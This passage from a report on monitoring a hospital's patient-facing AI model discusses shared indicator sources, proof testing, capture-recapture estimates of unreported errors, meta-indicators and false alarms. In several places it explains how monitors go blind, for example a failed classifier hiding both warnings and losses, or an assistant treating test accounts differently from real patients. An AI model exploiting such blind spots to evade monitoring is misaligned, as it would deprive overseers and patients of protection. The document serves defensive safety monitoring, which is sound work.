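| None | Dose changes | None |
| Nurse call log | Dose changes | None |
| Complaint form | Data privacy, dose changes | None |
| Medical guidance | Medicine advice, Spanish answers, dose changes | Medicine advice |
| Conversation log | Medicine advice, Spanish answers, dose changes, children | None |
| Classifier | All six | None |
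| Overnight program | All six | None |
| Settings page | All six | None |
| Test accounts | Not yet in use | None |

"None" in the last column means that every assumption still has at least one working indicator, though it may be crude. The managers could then remove sources in pairs. The eleven sources now in use make 55 pairs, and losing some of those pairs would still leave assumptions without an indicator. For example, if the classifier and the test accounts both failed, nothing would cover emergencies, Spanish answers or children. Whether those assumptions need another indicator depends on whether one event could plausibly disable both sources.

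### Testing whether an indicator still works

The table shows what each indicator depends on, but an indicator with good sources may still have stopped working. A proof test checks for this by feeding the indicator a known violation. Chemical plants regularly test their automatic shutdown equipment because some dangerous faults produce no warning. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the probability of a hidden fault keeps rising until someone tests the equipment and repairs any fault.

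The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) derives the average probability that an indicator is blind. If silent faults occur λ times a year and staff test every T years, this probability rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, so its average is about λT/2. With one silent fault every five years (λ = 0.2), a yearly test leaves the indicator blind 10% of the time, or about 36 days a year. A monthly test reduces this to about 0.8%, or three days a year. The 5% blindness in the report's earlier calculations corresponds to a test every six months.

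The formula assumes that faults arrive at a constant rate. The hospital's faults are more likely to follow changes, such as a new classifier version or a redesigned form, so staff should also run a test after each change.

Testing two indicators of the same assumption at different times reduces the time that both are blind. If staff test both every January, both are most likely to be blind in December. The average probability that independent faults have blinded both is then λ²T²/3, or 1.3%, instead of the 1% that comes from squaring 0.1. Testing one in January and the other in July lowers it to 0.8%. If staff who find one indicator blind immediately test the other, staggering the tests also shortens the average duration of a fault that blinds both from six months to three.

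At the hospital, a member of staff could submit a test complaint through the ordinary form and check that it is counted under the right heading. To test the classifier, staff could plant conversations that contain a known wrong dose. If the classifier catches 59 out of 59, the hospital can be 95% confident that the classifier misses fewer than about 5% of errors like those. Each other kind of error would need another 59 planted conversations. To test the alarm, staff can add enough planted cases to a copy of last month's data to trigger it, and see whether a manager gets the message. They have to keep all these test cases out of the real figures.

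No test finds every fault. HSE notes that staff cannot test some components while the plant is running, or without exposing workers to danger. The hospital has a similar limit. Each emergency drill occupies a nurse a real patient may need, so the hospital can't stage fifty at once to see whether the night shift copes.

Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* shows how much this matters. Suppose a test can reveal a share C of the silent faults, and only a full overhaul every T′ years reveals the rest. Average blindness is then about CλT/2 + (1 − C)λT′/2. With monthly tests that cover 80% of faults and an overhaul every five years, it is 0.007 + 0.1, or 0.107, which is slightly worse than with one perfect test a year. Testing weekly would barely change that, but an annual overhaul would reduce it to 0.027. For the hospital, an overhaul could mean retracing every indicator from the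 beginning and searching medical records for unreported harm.

A planted case tests only the steps after the point where staff insert it. Whoever files a test complaint already knows that something went wrong and intends to report it, so the test cannot show whether patients would notice an error or report it. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that perfect testing also assumes the same conditions as a real demand. The classifier may recognise a wrong dose that a pharmacist invents more easily than one the assistant produces, because pharmacists plant the kinds of error they know about.

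### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

Capture-recapture estimates how many real errors went unseen. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) traces the method to Carl Georg Johannes Petersen, who used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a Danish fjord. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked.

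Suppose the hospital learns of 40 wrong answers in a month from complaints and 50 from a transcript audit, with 4 on both lists. Complaints caught 4 of the 50 errors the audit found, or 8%. If they caught 8% of all errors, the total is 40/0.08, or 500. In general, N = n₁n₂/m, where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the overlap. The hospital has found 86 different errors, so by this estimate it missed another 414.

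The estimate is only correct if auditors are no more likely to find an error that patients report than any other error. Suppose there are 500 errors, 100 obvious and 400 subtle. Patients report 30 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones, and auditors find 30 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. The lists still contain 40 and 50 errors. But even if reporting and auditing are independent within each group, the expected overlap is now 9 obvious errors and half a subtle one, or about 10 in all. The formula then gives 40 × 50/10, or 200, although the true number is still 500.

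The hospital wanted to know whether complaints and audits miss the same errors, but the method assumes they don't. Keeping the two teams apart isn't enough to make that assumption true. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) notes that lists can depend on each other because of the nature of the events, even when the people who compile them never communicate.

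The two lists cannot reveal the problem either. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) says independence cannot be verified from such data and recommends designing both lists carefully or making separate estimates for different groups. Separate estimates would work in the example if someone could sort the errors into obvious and subtle. But the expected overlap is only half a subtle error, so the lists would often have no subtle errors in common, and the formula would divide by zero.

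A random audit is a better design because complaints don't influence which conversations the auditors read. But if there are 500 errors in a million conversations, auditors would have to read about 100,000 to find 50. A realistic audit would instead search for suspicious conversations, and would probably favour the obvious errors that patients also report.

Results from real records are mixed. Gjertsen and colleagues applied the method to deaths from work injuries in Norway between 2000 and 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246. Adding two compensation registers brought the number of deaths found to exactly 246. The researchers had expected the registers to depend on each other, because police, inspectors and doctors exchange information, but a test on three of them found no significant dependence.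 Pairing the inspectorate's records with one of the compensation registers gave an estimate of 265. A death at work is also much harder to overlook than a wrong answer in a chat.

The Dutch hospital study by Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues is closer to the hospital's situation. Patients and relatives reported nine adverse events and staff reported ten, with one event in common. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 90 from these reports, far short of the 498 in the medical records. This shows how unreliable an estimate is when it rests on a single match. It doesn't prove that the reports were dependent, since two independent lists of that length would share at least one event only about one time in six.

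An underestimate can still be useful. If shared visibility is the main source of error, the true number of wrong answers is probably higher than the estimate. The hospital should therefore act on an estimate of 200 a month, which is already above the safety case's limit of 100. It shouldn't be reassured by an estimate of 60, because the true number could still be over the limit. The hospital also has to match complaints to transcripts carefully, since a clerk who missed two of the four matches in the first example would raise the estimate from 500 to 1,000.

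### Indicators that check the other indicators

Ratiu and colleagues propose eight meta-SPIs, which are indicators that monitor other safety performance indicators (SPIs). One flags a loss that occurred without warning from any lower-level SPI. Another flags a high-level claim that was broken without such warning, which may come to light before anyone is hurt. A third flags an SPI that is violated again before staff have finished analysing the earlier violations, a sign that the safety team can't keep up. Others flag violations for which nobody finds a cause and responses that fail to stop the violations.

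At the hospital, the first of these would raise an alarm if a patient took a fatal dose on the assistant's advice while none of the indicators for medicine advice showed a problem. Managers would then know they had missed something. If nobody had chosen a suitable indicator, Leveson would have them ask why, because the same reason may have kept out other indicators.

This meta-SPI can itself fail, because it detects a problem only when a loss is recorded without an earlier warning. If the hospital learns of losses only through an incident count that the classifier produces, a failed classifier removes both the warnings and the losses. The meta-SPI then records no unforeseen losses, just as it would if the indicators were perfect. The hospital should therefore record losses from other sources, such as coroners' findings, legal claims or emergency department records, and should occasionally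 plant a test loss. Ratiu and colleagues call their set incomplete and have not yet validated it in use.

### What more indicators cost

More indicators mean more false alarms. If each of 20 independent indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, there will be at least one false alarm in 64% of months (1 − 0.95²⁰). Staff who have investigated a few may stop taking alarms seriously. But the average is only one false alarm a month, and the hospital's eleven indicators would produce about one every two months. That is tolerable if an alarm first leads to a few hours of checking, with a full review only if the checks find something.

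Stricter thresholds also reduce false alarms but make real problems harder to detect. If the pharmacists raised an alarm at four errors in their sample instead of three, false alarms would fall from about 1% of months to 0.1%, but their chance of detecting a tenfold rise in errors would fall from 83% to 66%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends formal hypothesis tests that need few expert-labelled cases, with separate tests for changes in the data and for declining performance. It also cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release, so having too many indicators is not yet the usual problem.

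A subtler objection is that people take less care when they think someone else is watching. Sagan (2004) warns in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make nuclear sites less secure. In the model, as described in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With those figures, the chance that at least one guard does the job peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six.

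Bunn replies that there is no public data on how strong this effect is, and that the result depends heavily on the form of the model. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the combined figure peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it approaches 100%. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated the problem in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's hypotheses, but a simulation can't measure how strong the effect is in practice.

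Bunn suggests collecting data from mock attacks designed by independent teams. The hospital could do this more easily by planting errors in conversations checked by one, two or three reviewers, without telling them which conversations are tests, and counting how many errors get through. Meanwhile, it can guard against the problem by naming, for each indicator, one person who must respond. Leveson warns that when two people control the same process, each may assume the other is acting. She also advises writing the response plan before any alarm sounds, when people have less reason to deny that something is wrong.

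Reading 5,000 conversations a month at two minutes each takes 167 hours, roughly the work of one full-time pharmacist. Software judges are cheaper but also need continuing work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) calls for audit logs, version tracking, monitoring for drift and periodic revalidation of any language model that judges answers in use.

Tracing may take less work than managers fear, because many of the assumptions it finds won't need continuous monitoring. Leveson reports that one structured search at a drinking-water plant identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the staff, who adopted 14. An early version of her own method listed 250 risks in a NASA safety programme, most of which did not need continual assessment.

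Patients may also object to strangers reading their conversations. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns that risks grow when the judging involves protected health information. Several of the added indicators avoid this problem because they use test accounts, phone counts or an automatic comparison of identities. The pharmacists need to see only 0.5% of conversations, without names. Capture-recapture makes privacy harder to protect because somebody has to match complaints to transcripts. In the Dutch study, the researchers generally had no access to the reporting systems. They matched patient identifiers that the hospitals supplied, then sent hospital officers 422 questionnaires asking what the matching reports were about. This protected patients reasonably well, but few hospitals would want to do it every month.

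### When sharing a metric is acceptable

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues for deliberately sharing monitors across tasks. In its example, an institution uses language models to summarise hospital stays, document consultations and write discharge instructions. All three tasks depend on summarising, so monitoring that ability across them could reveal a weakness that separate monitors might miss. Sharing monitors could also save work, although many of the qualities being monitored still need human review.

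Sharing is reasonable when all of these conditions hold:

- Proof tests show that the metric responds to a violation of each assumption, at the size that the safety case treats as serious.
- The assumptions do not back one another up.
- No foreseeable event would both break an assumption and blind the metric.
- Staff test the metric often enough to keep its average blindness below a stated limit.
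- After an alarm, staff check every assumption behind the metric, even if they have already found one fault.

Suppose the managers want to drop the staff who pose as parents and have the pharmacists look for diagnoses of children in their 5,000 conversations. This fails the condition about size, because even if the pharmacists found none, the assistant could still be diagnosing up to about 600 children a month, by the usual 95% bound. The pharmacists may as well note any diagnosis they see, but their sample can't replace the staff's check.

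A shared source is easier to accept if its failure is obvious. Several of the hospital's indicators rely on the same test accounts, but a broken account won't log in, so staff find out the same day. However, a successful login doesn't show whether the assistant treats test accounts differently from patients' accounts, so the managers would need to check that.

Sometimes the hospital has to accept a shared source that it would prefer to avoid, as with the medical guidance. Leveson advises engineers to note where they allowed a risk because they could not eliminate or control it, and to create indicators that would show if the decision was wrong. The managers can attach such a note to the claim about medicine advice in the safety case:

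| Entry | The hospital's record |
|---|---|
| Shared source | The hospital's medical guidance |
| Assumption affected | Medicine advice is wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations |
| Indicators that depend on it | Harmful advice, the pharmacists' sample and the scripted medicine questions |
| What could go unseen | Wrong advice that agrees with outdated guidance, for up to three months |
| Reason for accepting it | Reviewers need a common standard, and the hospital maintains only one |
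| Protection | A pharmacist from another hospital group compares the guidance with a national medicines reference every three months |
| Evidence that the decision was wrong | The comparison finds a dangerous dose, or a patient comes to harm while all three indicators are quiet |
| Person responsible | The medical director, who must renew the decision each year and whenever the guidance changes supplier or format |
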